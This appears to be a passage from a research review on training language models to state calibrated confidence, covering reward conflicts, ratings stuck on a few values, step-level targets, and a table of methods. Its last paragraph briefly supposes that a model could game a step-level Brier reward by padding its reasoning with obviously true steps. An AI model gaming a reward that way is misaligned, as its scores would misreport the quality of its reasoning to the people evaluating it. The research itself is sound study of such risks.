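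One possible reason is that the reward for a right answer is only 2*q* higher than for a wrong one with the same rating. On a hard problem that the model rates at 5%, the difference is only 0.1, compared with 1 under the ordinary reward. Training then pushes the model less strongly towards a solution, unless the algorithm rescales the rewards for each problem.

Some methods reduce the conflict by applying the accuracy reward only to the text of the answer and the calibration reward only to the rating. *CALIBER* keeps the accuracy reward but has the model give one rating before thinking and another afterwards. It trains the first to match the share of attempts that succeed and the second to match whether the answer is correct. For a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, this cut calibration error by 52.5% relative to the best method with a single rating, and accuracy was within 2.1 points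 of the best.

### Ratings that stay on a few values

A model can learn from a reward for low ratings only if it sometimes writes them. Wang, Luo and colleagues sampled ratings from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B before any confidence training, and fewer than 5% were below 50%. They proved that the push towards a particular rating *i* is proportional to

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

where π*ᵢ* is the chance that the model writes that rating, *uᵢ* is its average reward and *J* is the average over all ratings. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model writes "95%" in 999 cases out of 1,000 and "30%" in the other. The push towards "30%" is about 0.0004. If the model already wrote "30%" in one case out of five, the push would be 0.07, or 160 times as strong.

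Training Qwen3-8B with the Brier penalty lowered its calibration error, but its AUROC didn't rise during the run. The ratings mostly moved among a few favoured values. Discrimination still improved somewhat on mathematics tests, where the finished model scored 0.82, compared with 0.72 before training.

Their remedy is to fine-tune the model before the reinforcement learning, with equal numbers of examples for each confidence rating. The target rating for an answer is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the answer's own score, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If the model solves a question in 30 of 50 attempts, its right answers get a target of 80% and its wrong ones 30%. The model learns the ratings from all the attempts but the reasoning only from the right ones. Adding this stage to training with the Brier penalty cut calibration error on mathematics from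 0.14 to 0.09 and raised AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86. Four other training methods also improved on both measures.

Other researchers avoid sampling a written number during training. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a Brier score to the probabilities the model gives to all the permitted ratings, so a rating can influence training even if the model never writes it. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) derives confidence from the relative probability of two reserved tokens, so the confidence can be any value between 0 and 1.

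### What the targets measure

None of these methods trains a rating on whether a particular step is valid. In the pens example, the false subtraction got a rollout label of 75% because most continuations repaired it, so FineCE would teach the model to write 75% after it. The margin method makes the model answer immediately, which leaves less opportunity for repair but can penalise a sound beginning. A model made to answer straight after "60 pens in all" might fail only because too much work remained.

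The table shows what each method trained on and what researchers tested it against. It includes the Qwen3-4B models that Wu, Liu and colleagues trained to rate single claims.

| Method | What the rating covers | Training target | Tested against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Answer | Correctness of the answer | Final answers |
| Jang and colleagues | Answer | Share of ten attempts that were right | Final answers |
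| Han and colleagues | Partial or whole answer | Success of continuations | Final answers |
| Lee and Lee | Whole chain, and answer | Correctness of the answer | Final answers and a model judge's verdict on the whole chain |
| Wang, Zuo and colleagues | Partial chain | Success of immediate answers | Immediate and final answers |
| Wu, Liu and colleagues | Single claims | Correctness of the answer | Final answers and GPT-5's labels for single claims |

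Only Wu, Liu and colleagues compared ratings with labels for separate parts of the reasoning. Their models ranked claims by correctness well above chance, so training on final answers can teach a model something about which claims are wrong. Lee and Lee used a judge that decided whether the reasoning as a whole supported the right answer. RL-ARC improved calibration against those verdicts more than the plain Brier penalty did, but the verdicts don't identify which steps are faulty.

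The Brier penalty would also work for steps if *z* recorded whether the step was valid. The model would then learn the probability that the labeller marks a step correct, so it would also learn the labeller's mistakes. The reward would need a safeguard against padding, because a model could improve its average score by adding steps that are obviously true.
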